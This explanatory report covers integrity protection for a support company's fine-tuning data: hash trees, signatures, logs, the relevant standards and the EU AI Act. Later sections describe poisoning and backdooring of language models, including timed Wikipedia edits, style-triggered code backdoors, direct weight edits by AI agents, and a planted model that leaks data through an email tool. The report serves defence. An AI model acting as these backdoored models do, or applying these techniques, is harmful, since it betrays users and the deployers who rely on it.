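Suppose someone changes "Five working days" to "Nine working days" in conversation 7,301. The table shows part of the change's path through the tree.

| Level | Hashes at this level | Hash that changes |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 20,000 | 7,301st |
| 1 | 10,000 | 3,651st |
| 2 | 5,000 | 1,826th |
| 3 | 2,500 | 913th |
| … | … | … |
| 13 | 3 | 1st |
| 14 | 2 | 1st |
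| 15 (root) | 1 | Root |

Sixteen of the tree's 39,999 hashes change. If the company has kept the approved tree, its software can find conversation 7,301 by starting at the two roots and following the mismatches down, with one comparison per level. *Structure-Aware Merkle Trees for Tamper-Localizable Dataset and Model Integrity* (2026) uses hash trees to locate changes in models as well as datasets.

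The tree also lets the company prove that one conversation was in the approved file without showing anyone the other 19,999. An auditor who already has the root needs only the conversation, its random number and the 15 neighbouring hashes between it and the root, which total 480 bytes. The auditor hashes the conversation with its random number, combines the result with each neighbouring hash in turn and checks that the final value equals the root. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) uses such proofs to show that a document belonged to a dataset. The random numbers protect the other customers, because support messages are often short and predictable, and an auditor could otherwise guess a neighbouring conversation and confirm the guess by hashing it.

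### Digital signatures

An attacker who can replace the whole dataset can also build a new tree with a new root. A digital signature ties the root to a person. The signer has a secret key and publishes a matching public key, which lets other people check signatures but not make them.

Leslie Lamport described one of the simplest signature schemes in 1979, and it needs only a hash function. The reviewer generates 256 pairs of secret random numbers, s_{i,0} and s_{i,1}, and publishes the hashes of all 512 as the public key. To sign a hash m with bits m₁ to m₂₅₆, the reviewer reveals one number from each pair, s_{i,0} if the bit is 0 and s_{i,1} if it is 1. Anyone can then check that

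$$H(s_{i,m_i})=p_{i,m_i}\quad\text{for } i=1,\dots,256$$

where p is the public key. The hash of an altered statement would differ from m in about 128 bits. For each of those bits, a forger would need a secret number that the reviewer never revealed, and guessing one takes about 2²⁵⁶ attempts.

A Lamport key is safe for only one signature, because a second would reveal both numbers in about half the pairs. The US standard FIPS 205 extends the same principle to keys that can sign many times. It is one of two standards the NSA guide cites when recommending quantum-resistant signatures for fine-tuning data. Most signatures today rely on mathematical problems that a large quantum computer could solve, so someone might one day forge an old approval.

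The checker must get the public key from somewhere the attacker can't change. A certificate authority can vouch that a key belongs to a certain person or company, and the NSA guide encourages organisations to use one.

### Append-only logs and write-once storage

A signature alone doesn't show in what order approvals happened, and a dishonest administrator could delete an embarrassing one. An append-only log prevents this from going unnoticed by linking each entry to the one before it. If x_k is the k-th entry, the log computes

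$$c_k=H(c_{k-1}\,\|\,x_k)$$

Changing an old entry changes every later value of c, so anyone who has recorded the latest value can detect the change. If nobody outside the company has a copy, an administrator could rebuild the whole log, so some organisations publish the latest value or use a public log. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), which proposes a signed pipeline for audio training data, suggests recording the root in git, in a public certificate log or on a blockchain. Git history is the weakest of these unless other people keep copies, because an administrator can usually rewrite it.

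A signed root and a complete log don't stop someone from deleting the conversations in the dataset. Write-once storage blocks overwriting and deletion until a date the company sets in advance. Cloud providers offer this as an option, and under the strictest settings, even administrators can't override it. The company can also restore the stored copy after an attack. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, recommends that operators be able to restore a "known good state".

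### The support company's file from approval to training

With these parts in place, the company handles its dataset as follows.

1. Software puts each conversation into one fixed format. Even a different order of fields or type of line break would change a hash.
2. It generates the random numbers, hashes the 20,000 conversations and builds the tree.
3. The reviewer signs a short statement containing the root, the number of conversations, the version number and the date.
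4. The company copies the conversations and the tree to write-once storage and adds the signed statement to the log.
5. Before fine-tuning, the training program checks the signature, rebuilds the tree from the conversations it has loaded and compares the new root with the signed one.
6. If the roots differ, the program stops before making a single update.
7. After a successful run, the company signs a second statement that links the finished model to the dataset.

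In step 5, the settings for the run must specify the expected root. Otherwise an engineer could load last month's file by mistake, and its signature would still pass the check because it is valid. The program must also check the same copy of the data that it trains on, because someone could alter a file on disk between the check and the first update.

When a check fails, the NSA guide tells organisations to abort the run and audit the whole database for changes. The pipeline in *Poisoned Acoustics* also aborts on a mismatch, before it loads any data.

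The code that turns conversations into training input runs after the approval, so the company needs another check at that step. *Poisoned Acoustics* describes a pipeline in which every stage signs its output before the next stage uses it. The company could also run its conversion script on a second, separately managed machine and compare the hashes of the results. If malicious software on one machine had swapped the speakers in 100 conversations, the hashes would differ. The comparison would not catch a mistake in the script itself, because both machines would produce the same wrong output.

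Three months later, an employee removes 50 outdated conversations, edits 10 and adds 1,250, bringing the total to 21,200. Comparing the hashes with the baseline's identifies exactly these changes, so the reviewer can check 1,310 items instead of the whole file. The NSA guide recommends that whoever changes the data sign the revision, and that the database store an edited record as a new entry that documents the change. The employee therefore signs the revision, and the reviewer signs a new baseline that includes the previous root. If the old store-credit tickets had arrived in an update like this, the log would show who exported them and when.

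### Linking the dataset to the model

The statement in step 7 contains the hash of the finished weights, the root of the dataset, the hash of the base model, the version of the training code and the settings. If someone discovers bad conversations a year later, the company can look up every model it trained on them.

However, the statement is only a signed claim that the training happened this way. A dishonest engineer could train on a different file and sign the usual statement. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* describes the same limit in its own system, which protects records from tampering but doesn't prove that the training was done correctly. Repeating the run is an imperfect test, because randomness and differences between processors can change the weights slightly, and even a slight change gives a completely different hash.

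*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that current practice lacks an efficient cryptographic link between training data and the resulting model. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) tries to provide one with zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement about data without revealing the data. The proof would show that a model came from a particular dataset under stated rules.

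### What else needs a signature

A signed dataset is little use if an attacker can change something else that shapes the assistant. The table lists the other main things an attacker could change, with an invented example of what could go wrong with each.

| Item | Harmful change |
|---|---|
| Base model | Someone substitutes a copy with a backdoor |
| Adapter | An attacker replaces the small file that holds the company's fine-tuning |
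| Learned prompt vectors | New vectors waive the identity check, and no reader can tell |
| Preference data | Someone swaps the preferred and rejected replies in 100 pairs |
| Reward code | A reversed sign rewards the worst replies |
| System prompt | One added sentence tells the assistant to refuse refunds |
| Test set | Someone deletes the tests that cover identity checks |

OWASP recommends version control and restricted access for system prompts, preference data, reward functions and agent settings, with different people writing, reviewing and deploying them. A hash of OpenAI's reward code would have shown which version produced the strange model, but it would not have prevented the reversed sign in the reward if the team had approved the rewritten program.

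Test sets need the same protection as training data. If the company signs the root of its test set before training starts and keeps the questions private, it can later show that it didn't drop the tests its assistant failed.

*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through templates, the small supporting files that wrap a user's message before it reaches the model. People often sign the weights but not the templates, because they regard templates as editable code. Signing the complete release and checking the signature when the model runs would have blocked the attack.

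Converting a model to another format also breaks the link to its signature. Many organisations quantise a model before running it, storing its weights with fewer digits to save memory. This creates a new file with a new hash. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) calls this a "verifiability gap". Closing it requires at least a second signed statement that names both files.

### Guidance from security agencies and standards bodies

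The joint guide by the NSA, the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and their allies recommends signatures for data used in fine-tuning, in training on human feedback and in any other later process that changes a model's weights. It also recommends a signed, append-only record of changes, so that "no single entity can undetectably manipulate the data". It advises organisations that buy data to consider requiring the supplier to certify that the data contains no known compromised material. The guide doesn't bind private companies.

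Some of the guide's other advice fits poorly with the evidence on backdoors. It suggests adding good data to outnumber the poisoned samples, but Souly and colleagues found later that year that even a hundred times more clean data barely affected a backdoor. It also treats sudden changes in a system's performance as a likely sign of an attack and gradual ones as a sign that customers' questions have changed, but the assistant with the odd phrase would show neither kind of change.

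OWASP covers malicious agent training, meaning backdoors and biased fine-tuning in agents. It recommends training processes that others can repeat, records of who handled each component, and adversarial testing before release. It also recommends that developers record a fingerprint of the approved weights after training and compare it before deployment and at every update. This comparison would reveal later edits to the weights, but not a backdoor learned during training, because the approved weights would already contain it.

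For agents, OWASP also recommends a list of every component, including tools, plug-ins and configuration files. The deployment system should reject any agent that doesn't match its approved list. OWASP warns that such records are only as reliable as the information in them, and that suppliers can omit or misstate where data came from.

ETSI's standard, which took effect in national standards across Europe during 2026, is more modest and does not require anyone to sign a dataset. Developers must publish hashes for the model components they release, so that others can check them. If they train on public data, they must document where it came from and how they used it, because people tend to discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. The standard also recommends keeping a log of changes to system prompts.

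### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for data poisoning, meaning attacks on the training dataset. This requirement is in Article 15(5), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 15*. It doesn't mention hashes or signatures, so a provider could argue that other measures are enough.

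Paragraph 4 covers errors and faults in general. It also requires providers of systems that keep learning after release to reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later training. Nobody planted the store-credit tickets, so they would fall under this paragraph rather than the one on attacks.

Neither paragraph applies yet. According to the law firm Cooley, a regulation that amended the Act and extended its deadlines came into force on 27 July 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. The support company's assistant would probably not count as high-risk, but one that decided whether customers could have credit might.

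Providers who follow an officially recognised standard are legally presumed to comply. By October 2026, the Act had only one such standard, which covered quality management. The standard for Article 15(5) is still a draft. CEN-CENELEC's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026) has separate clauses on preventing, detecting and responding to data poisoning, and another on testing whether a system resists it. Providers may replace a technique that isn't reasonably attainable with another if they justify the choice. Public comment on the draft closed on 15 July 2026, according to DIN's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026).

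### Working tools and what they can detect

The most developed signing tool was built for models. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents a common format from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. The software lists every file in a folder with its hash and signs the list. To verify the folder, it first checks the signature and then recomputes the hashes (*model-signing 1.1.1*).

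The same approach works for datasets. A talk at SciPy (2025), a conference on scientific programming, proposed a single signed list for models, datasets and related files, and *Sentry* (2025) also signs models and datasets. But the format records hashes per file. If the support company keeps its 20,000 conversations in one file, the tool will detect a change without showing which conversation changed. To find out, the company would need its own hash tree or a separate file for each conversation.

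Trail of Bits' *Datasig* has a different purpose, which is to estimate how similar two datasets are without access to their contents. It hashes every record, applies 400 different functions to the hashes and keeps the smallest result from each. For an ideal set of functions, the chance that two datasets have the same smallest value is

$$J=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

the number of records they share divided by the number of different records in the two together. The share of the 400 values that match is therefore an estimate of J. In a test on images of handwritten digits, Datasig put the similarity between a dataset and half of itself at 52.5%, when the true figure was 50%.

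Datasig would usually detect a change if someone replaced 100 conversations in 20,000, even though Trail of Bits gives an error margin of about 5%. J would be 19,900/20,100, or about 99%, so the chance that at least one of the 400 values differs would be 1 − J⁴⁰⁰, or 98%. If someone changed only one conversation, the chance would be 4%, whereas an ordinary hash would catch the change every time. Datasig is better suited to checking whether a model's training data overlaps heavily with a dataset that later turns out to be bad. The published version is a prototype that supports image datasets, so the company would have to adapt it.

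Machine-readable inventories connect these pieces by listing a system's models, datasets and software. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* cites CycloneDX, an internationally standardised inventory format that covers models and datasets, and a draft for signed records running from training data to a model's output. If a vendor's data proved bad, a company with many assistants could search its inventory to find the affected ones quickly.

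### How common signing is

There appears to be no public survey of how many organisations sign their fine-tuning data. The available figures are for models, mostly from Hugging Face, the largest model-sharing site.

*An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed changes in 132 of 63,182 model repositories on Hugging Face, or 0.21%. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) noted that Hugging Face did not publish its users' public keys, so outsiders couldn't check the signatures and had to rely on the site's own label.

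Large publishers have since made progress. NVIDIA signs all the models in its NGC catalogue. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped develop the OpenSSF format, reports that Google's Kaggle is adopting it too. But a signature protects only users who check it, and *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) found that checking NVIDIA's signatures at download remains a manual step. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026), another industry group, has published maturity levels for organisations that want to introduce signing gradually.

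*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined the descriptions of 1.92 million models on Hugging Face and found that only 7.1% listed the training data. Someone who downloads one of the other models can't look for a signed dataset, because the description doesn't identify one. Companies may sign more of their private data than these figures suggest, but outsiders can't tell.

### Keys, deletion requests and data that changes daily

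Hashing takes little time. At 500 megabytes a second, a 350-gigabyte model takes about 12 minutes, and 20,000 conversations take less than a second. Keeping the signing keys safe is harder. A thief with the reviewer's key can approve any dataset, and if the reviewer loses the key, the company has to distribute a new public key to every system that checks signatures. The company can keep the signing key in a device that signs without releasing it, and require signatures from two people.

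Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes an alternative in which the signer doesn't keep a long-term key. The signer logs in with an ordinary account, and Sigstore, a free signing service, ties a short-lived key to that identity and records the signature in a public log. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) reports that this greatly reduces the work of managing keys. It also cites studies in which developers' willingness to sign depended heavily on how well the tools fitted their usual work. But anyone who takes over the signer's account can sign datasets. The false signature would appear in the public log, but someone at the company would have to be watching the log to notice it. Some companies may also not want to make public who approves their data and when.

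Deletion requests conflict with immutable storage, because a customer may have a legal right to have a conversation erased and write-once storage is designed to prevent erasure. The NSA guide recommends append-only databases "where feasible" and acknowledges that organisations may need to delete old material.

To get round the conflict, the company can encrypt each conversation with a separate key and keep the keys outside the write-once storage. When a customer asks for deletion, the company destroys the key and the random number n_i. The encrypted text remains, but nobody can read it or use the hash ℓ_i to confirm a guess about what it said. The company can still check the other 19,999 conversations against the signed root, because the tree needs only the hash of the missing one. Whether that hash still counts as personal data is a legal question. After the deletion, the company can no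 longer repeat the training exactly, or inspect the conversation if it later comes under suspicion. Destroying the key also doesn't remove what a model has already learned from the conversation.

Some datasets change daily, and Trail of Bits points out that without a record of the data's exact state at training time, nobody can verify anything about it later. The company can keep such a record while it continues to collect conversations. Its software can hash each day's arrivals and add the day's root to the log, and the reviewer can approve a selection from these batches before each training run. This works well for an assistant that the company retrains every few months. If the company retrained it every night, it would need 365 approvals a year, and probably nobody would read the changes carefully before signing.

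The timing of the freeze can also help an attacker. The NSA guide cites an analysis of Wikipedia, which releases copies of its content at known times twice a month. Someone who edits pages just before a copy is taken can get false text into it before other editors notice, and could poison as much as 6.5% of the encyclopedia this way. The guide recommends copying pages in random order or freezing edits long enough for people to review them. The support company could hold customer feedback for a few weeks before training on it, so that employees have time to spot a sudden surge of messages from new accounts.

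## What a valid signature proves and what it does not

Suppose the support company has followed the whole procedure. The reviewer has signed the root, the training program has checked it, and the assistant is ready for release. Someone at the company could now argue that the assistant is safe:

1. The data was clean when the reviewer signed it.
2. Nobody has changed the data since then.
3. The signers are honest, and only they can use their keys.
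4. The training run used this data and nothing else.
5. The base model was sound.
6. Therefore, the assistant has no planted behaviour.

A valid signature is good evidence for the second premise if the third is true, but the company needs other evidence for the other four. Suppose it gives each premise an independent 95% chance of being true. The chance that all five are true is then 0.95⁵, or about 77%. If signing makes the second premise certain, the chance rises to 0.95⁴, or about 81%.

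The argument also leaves out the possibility that someone could edit the model after training. The company can detect such edits by comparing the signed hash of the finished weights with the hash of the weights it runs.

### Clean when signed

A signature covers whatever the reviewer approved. The old store-credit tickets and the vendor's conversations with the odd phrase were both in the file when the reviewer approved it, so the signature is valid and every later signature check will pass.

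Two attacks on web data differ in this respect. The NSA guide of May 2025 takes both from *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical*, published by Carlini and colleagues in 2023.

An attacker can buy expired domains and change the content behind a dataset's links. In 2023, enough domains for this attack often cost about $1,000, and as little as $60 for the image dataset COYO-700M. Users can detect the change by comparing the content they download with a hash the curator made when listing the page.

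In the second attack, someone edits Wikipedia just before it takes a scheduled copy. By the 2023 estimate, such edits could poison up to 6.5% of the encyclopedia. A hash of that copy will verify the false text as unaltered, and the corrected page will fail the check.

The difference is one of timing. If the bad content appears at time t_bad, the curator makes the hash at t_hash and the developer downloads the data at t_use, the hash reveals the attack only when

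$$t_{\text{hash}}<t_{\text{bad}}<t_{\text{use}}$$

The vendor's writer submits the bad conversations before t_hash, so that attack resembles the Wikipedia edit. Pages that a program collects from all over the web may have no trusted earlier version to hash. The guide suggests that developers accept an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different sites, which would be harder for an attacker to arrange. This doesn't help the support company, because each of its conversations exists in only one place.

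Defenders of signing can reply that it is meant to guarantee that the company trains on the same data the reviewer inspected, not to judge the content. Without that guarantee, even a perfect inspection would prove little about the file later used for training. This is a good reply, but it makes the first premise depend entirely on the inspection.

A supplier's certificate that its data contains no known compromised material offers little assurance, because a supplier that has never looked for any can honestly sign one. The buyer would learn more from a contract that specified which checks the supplier must run.

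Cleanliness can also expire while the signature stays valid, if the company moves to a base model that the same conversations affect differently.

### Unchanged since then

With SHA-256, the chance that an altered file still matches the signed root is negligible, so an attacker would do better to target the check. Someone who controls the training machine can change the conversations and also change the program that compares the roots so that it reports a match. A check that only prints a warning is even easier to defeat, because an engineer with a deadline may ignore it.

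The company can reduce this risk by having a separately managed machine check the data and pass it to the training machine only if the roots match. The training machine still has to be trustworthy after that, which is part of the fourth premise.

The training data can also change while the file stays the same. If some conversations link to the returns policy and the training program fetches the page during the run, the hash covers the address but not the page. The curators of COYO-700M have the same problem. The company can solve it by storing the page's text in the dataset before signing.

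### Honest signers and safe keys

A software attack in June 2026 shows why the third premise may not hold. According to NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case*, attackers spreading a worm called Miasma took over the credentials that an automated build system used to publish software. They released malicious versions of 32 packages in a Red Hat collection on npm, the main registry for JavaScript code. The packages carried signatures intended to certify how they were built, so checking for a signature would not have exposed them. Attackers could release a signed malicious dataset in the same way.

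The usual remedy for stolen keys is to require two signatures. If each signer's key has a 2% chance of being stolen in a year, and the thefts are independent, the chance of losing both is 0.04%. But if half of that 2% comes from break-ins to a shared system that expose both keys, the chance of losing both is about 1%. The second signature halves the risk instead of dividing it by 50. The two signers should therefore use separate devices and accounts.

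Two signatures also mean a dishonest reviewer needs an accomplice. They help less against an honest mistake if the second person signs because the first did. Both signers may rely on the same software to display the conversations, and faulty or malicious software could show them one file while they sign the root of another. Each signer can guard against this by opening a few random conversations on a different machine and checking them against the root.

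### This data and nothing else

Someone who controls the code that turns the signed file into training input can change what the model learns without touching the file.

For example, an altered program could feed the model each of the 100 old store-credit tickets twenty times per pass, and the dataset's root would still be correct. In the earlier toy calculation, 100 old tickets among 2,000 refund conversations led the assistant to push store credit 5% of the time. With the repeats, the model sees 2,000 examples that push store credit and 1,900 that don't, so the figure rises to 51%.

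The order of the records can matter too. Suppose p is the assistant's tendency to push store credit, y is 1 for an old ticket and 0 for any other refund conversation, and each conversation moves p a hundredth of the way towards y:

$$p\leftarrow p+0.01\,(y-p)$$

If p starts at zero, one pass in random order leaves it at about 5% on average. If the 100 tickets come last, p ends at 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. If they come first, the other 1,900 conversations bring it back to almost zero. Real training has more weights and usually several passes, so the effect of order may be smaller. But Souly and colleagues also found that a backdoor nearly vanished when a long stretch of clean examples followed the bad ones.

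The hash tree fixes the order in which the company stores the conversations, but the training program normally shuffles them. To fix the training order too, the company can calculate the random seed for the shuffle from the signed root and the run number. An engineer could still repeat the run until a convenient order came up, so the log should record every attempt.

Proving that a fine-tuning run used certain data is much easier than proving that it used nothing else. An engineer could load a second file alongside the approved one, or add a short round of fine-tuning after the approved run. In both cases, the model would still have learned from all 20,000 signed conversations.

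### Proving what happened during training

A zero-knowledge proof could cover the whole of the fourth premise by showing that a stated calculation on the signed data, and no other, produced the weights. But Zhang, Pal and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs Through Backdooring*, put the slowdown from such proofs at around a thousandfold. They also describe a specialised system that cut the work about 25-fold compared with general-purpose proofs, but it still needed 15 minutes per update for an image-recognition model with about 10 million weights and batches of 16. At that speed, the 1,250 updates in one pass through the support company's conversations would take 13 days, and a language model with 8 billion weights is 800 times larger than the image-recognition model.

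Proof-of-Learning, a method from 2021, asks much less of whoever trains the model. The trainer saves the weights at regular intervals, along with the settings, the exact batches used and signatures of that data. An auditor picks a stretch of the run, starts from the saved weights W_{k−1}, repeats the updates to get W′_k and checks whether

$$\lVert W'_k-W_k\rVert\le\delta$$

The tolerance δ allows for small differences between repeated runs, but researchers, including the method's inventors, later found practical attacks that exploit it.

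Auditing also takes a lot of storage and computation. The support company's three passes make about 234 updates. If it saved an 8-billion-weight model every nine updates, it would split the training into 26 stretches and store about 416 gigabytes of weights. If someone had added extra data in one stretch, an auditor who repeated five at random would have only a 19% chance of picking it. The auditor also needs access to the weights, which providers of closed models don't give.

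Hardware attestation replaces the repeated calculation with trust in a chip. The training program runs in a secure enclave, a protected area that other software on the machine can't alter. The chip hashes the program as it loads, and signs a report containing that hash with a key that the chip's manufacturer installed. If the program accepts only data with the right root and adds that root and the hash of the finished weights to the report, the report links the code, the data and the model.

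The chip performs ordinary training, so this should be far faster than a zero-knowledge proof, but the company needs suitable hardware and has to trust the chip's maker. Anyone who extracted the chip's key could forge reports. The report identifies the program but doesn't show that it is correct, so a script that swaps the speakers in 100 conversations would still get a valid report. The NSA recommends secure enclaves for processing AI data but gives no cost figures.

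Zhang, Pal and colleagues propose a statistical check that needs much less computation, for customers who pay another company to fine-tune a model and want to know whether the company used their data. Their method, vTune, uses a harmless backdoor. The customer adds a few records, under 1% of the dataset, that pair a secret phrase in the question with an unlikely phrase in the reply. After training, the customer sends questions containing the secret phrase and counts how often the replies contain the unlikely phrase.

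Suppose a model that never saw these records would produce the unlikely phrase with probability at most p. The chance that it would do so in at least F of N tests is then no more than

$$\sum_{k=F}^{N}\binom{N}{k}p^k(1-p)^{N-k}$$

If p is 1 in 10,000 and the phrase comes back in five of ten tests, this chance is about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁸. Zhang, Pal and colleagues report values around 10⁻⁴⁰ in experiments on open models and GPT-4. The check added about 1% to the provider's work and didn't harm the model's performance on its tasks. The backdoor never went off in 100 test prompts without the secret phrase.

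vTune works because a small number of examples can reliably create a backdoor, which is also why poisoning works. But it addresses only half of the fourth premise. A provider that trained on the customer's file plus 100 bad conversations from somewhere else would pass. vTune would catch a provider that took the money and returned the base model unchanged, which is the kind of fraud it was designed for.

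### A sound base model

The support company didn't train its base model and probably can't see the data it was trained on. Signing 20,000 conversations doesn't affect what the model had already learned.

Tampering with a finished model has become very cheap. In July 2026, Katie Paxton-Fear altered an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, in about an hour for less than $100. TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026) describes Paxton-Fear as a security lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University and an advocate for the security company Semgrep. Antipov's *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта* (2026) describes the experiment and links to Paxton-Fear's thread on X.

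Paxton-Fear first fine-tuned the model to write code in a different style, which it kept using even after being directly instructed to switch back. Ten training examples were then enough to make it regularly write code with a flaw that could let an attacker run commands remotely. The flaw also appeared in answers to new requests on unfamiliar subjects. Paxton-Fear found larger models easier to alter than small ones.

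Antipov doesn't name the model or give an attack success rate, so the experiment is better evidence that tampering takes few resources than that it works reliably. Antipov doesn't mention a trigger either. If the model wrote flawed code regardless of the request, it had a lasting bias, which ordinary tests would have a fair chance of finding.

AISLE used a trigger. Its researcher, working alone with one graphics processor, altered several open-weight models in between 14 minutes and a few hours each. The models added a malicious payload whenever they changed the code of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, but behaved normally on every other task tested. In *Poison with Style*, a 2026 conference paper, the trigger is the developer's own coding style, so nobody has to add a special word to the prompt. The altered model wrote code with a certain type of flaw in 95% of triggered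 cases, and its scores on standard coding tests fell by less than 5%.

Attackers can plant a hidden rule in a downloaded model without any training data by editing its weights directly, as the security company Synacktiv describes. *AI Agents Plant Hidden Backdoors in Vision Models by Editing Weights Directly* (Faisal, 2026) reports that researchers at Purdue and Stony Brook had AI agents do this work. The agents gave five small models that read images and text backdoors for under $30 each, in some cases changing as little as 0.0003% of the weights, which is 9,000 numbers in a model with 3 billion weights. A dataset signature could not have recorded these changes, because the agents did not use a dataset to make them.

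Kaplan (2026) argues in *The Mole in the Model* that running a downloaded model on a company's own computers protects only against someone watching the network, though companies sometimes assume it makes the model safe. An agent has tools, Kaplan notes, and can do harm from inside. To demonstrate this, Kaplan built a model that quietly sent data out through an email tool when it worked on drug development. The support assistant can change customers' accounts, so it could cause damage without contacting an attacker.

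The best reply to these demonstrations is that the company can check what it downloads. flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* points out that an altered copy has a different hash, so anyone who accepts only the original release is unaffected. This check defends against Paxton-Fear's and AISLE's attacks, provided the company gets the correct hash from the developer and not from the download page.

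Many people deliberately download altered models. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues) counts over 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has removed their tendency to refuse requests. Most come from individuals, and some have millions of downloads. The advertised change alters the weights, so the hash won't match the original model's whether or not someone has also made a malicious change.

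The right hash also doesn't help if the original release was already compromised. A few hundred bad documents in the pretraining data can be enough for a simple backdoor, and the backdoor that made Hu and colleagues' agents run an attacker's command survived all later clean training. Researchers have also built models that misbehave only after a user fine-tunes them, so the support company could test such a base model on arrival and find nothing wrong.

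Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) compares the problem to one the computer scientist Ken Thompson described in 1984. Thompson imagined a compiler (the program that turns source code into a working program) that secretly added a backdoor to everything it compiled, including new versions of itself. Programmers could read all the source code and find nothing wrong. Similarly, the company could read all 20,000 conversations and learn nothing about a backdoor in the base model.

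Programmers can detect Thompson's attack by rebuilding the compiler with an independent one and comparing the results. flyingpenguin suggests retraining from verified data as the equivalent for models. This isn't a practical check for most companies because the developer would have to publish the data, which few do, and retraining would cost as much as the original training. The two sets of weights also would not match exactly.

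As of July 2026, Semgrep knew of no public evidence that anyone had deliberately poisoned a widely used open model. But Semgrep also says such backdoors can't be reliably detected, so the lack of known cases is weaker evidence of safety than it would be for ordinary software. Microsoft describes its research as groundwork for a practical scanner. Until one exists, the fifth premise depends largely on the developer's reputation. The NSA guide advises caution with any base model unless its developer can say what data went into it and certify that none of that data was known to be compromised.

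### After a bad model has been released

Suppose the first premise is false, and the vendor's 100 conversations were in the signed file. Six months later, a customer reports that the assistant changed an account without asking for identification, in response to a message that contained the odd phrase.

The company can search the frozen dataset for the phrase and find all 100 conversations, even if employees have since deleted them from the working copy. The provenance record shows which vendor supplied them, and also which writer if the company asked for that detail. The company can then check everything else that writer submitted, including conversations with different phrases. In the accidental version, the company can use the dates of the old tickets to trace the problem to the forgotten policy.

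Sometimes the company will know how the assistant misbehaves but not which records caused this. Suppose it has kept all 16 versions it released, each fine-tuned from the same base model on the latest baseline at the time. Every version since the bad data arrived has the fault, including the newest. Testing the eighth version shows whether the data arrived by then or later, and each further test halves the remaining range. Four tests are enough to find the first faulty version, because 2⁴ = 16. The company then needs to examine only the records its employees added or edited for that version.

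The company can also use the same records to limit the damage. After finding the affected models through the signed statements, it can use their release dates to work out when customers were using them. It can then search the chats from that period for the odd phrase and check the account changes that followed. Without the statements, it might have to treat every assistant it had trained as suspect.

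Meanwhile, the company can switch back to an older assistant that wasn't trained on the conversations, then train a new one on the signed file, leaving those conversations out. The older assistant may lack information about recent products, but it can serve customers until the new one is ready. If the fault came from the base model, the company will need a different base model.

The bad baseline still has a valid signature, so an engineer could train on it again by accident. To prevent this, the company should add a signed withdrawal to the log and have the training program check the log for withdrawals before it starts. The company should keep the withdrawn file as evidence.

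Signing may also discourage insiders. An employee who has to sign every change with a personal key can't easily blame a colleague, and the second signer might notice a bad change. How much this deters people is uncertain, and it doesn't stop a thief who uses someone else's key. The log would then show an innocent person's signature, so the company should treat a signature as a lead and check login records and devices before accusing anyone. Signing would also do little to deter the vendor's writer if the record named only the vendor.

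## Checking the content of the data before it is signed

The support company's reviewer has to decide whether to approve 20,000 conversations. Any bad conversation the reviewer misses becomes part of the signed file. Several methods can help find bad records, but each relies on an assumption about what those records are like.

### Malicious, anomalous and harmful records

A record is malicious if someone planted it to change the model's behaviour, anomalous if it looks unlike the rest of the data, and harmful if training on it makes the model worse. A record can have any one of these properties without the other two.

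| Record | Malicious | Anomalous | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary-looking planted conversation, one of too few to create a backdoor | Yes | No | No |
| A genuine complaint that a customer wrote in verse | No | Yes | No |
| An old store-credit ticket | No | No | Yes |

The first row corresponds to Boisvert and colleagues' retail experiment, where 40 planted recordings had no effect. For the third row, Li and colleagues found in their survey of fine-tuning security that entirely benign examples can weaken a model's safety training.

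Whether a record is harmful also depends on the records around it. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 600 outdated bird names, all given in reply to users with the same first name. The model then wrote like someone from the 19th century in 8.1% of its replies to users with that name on other subjects. When they added 20,000 modern bird names given to users with other names, the figure rose to 71.9%, but it stayed low for the other users.

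They suggest that a model trained only on the outdated names links the old-fashioned style to questions about birds, so it rarely uses the style elsewhere. When the modern names are included, the topic no longer predicts the style, and the user's name becomes the best predictor. A company that tested a vendor's batch by itself could therefore find nothing wrong, then create a backdoor by mixing the batch with good data.

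How bad a record looks is also a poor guide to how much damage it does. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* used WildGuard, a classifier for harmful text, which told bad advice from good almost perfectly. A model trained on bad career advice gave misaligned answers 45% of the time. Removing the 20% of records that WildGuard rated most harmful barely changed this rate. Removing the 20% with the highest estimated influence on the misaligned behaviour lowered it to 40%, and removing the 20% with the lowest raised it to almost 55%.

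### Reading a sample

The simplest check is for the reviewer to read some conversations at random. If the reviewer reads 500 and recognises a bad one with probability r, the chance of catching at least one of the 100 is about

$$1-\left(1-\frac{500\,r}{20{,}000}\right)^{100}$$

A reviewer who recognises every bad conversation (r = 1) has a 92% chance of catching at least one in the sample. If the reviewer recognises only one in ten (r = 0.1), the chance falls to 22%. At that rate, reading the whole file would almost certainly turn up at least one bad conversation, but the reviewer would still miss about 90 of the 100, and the reading would take 333 hours at a minute per conversation.

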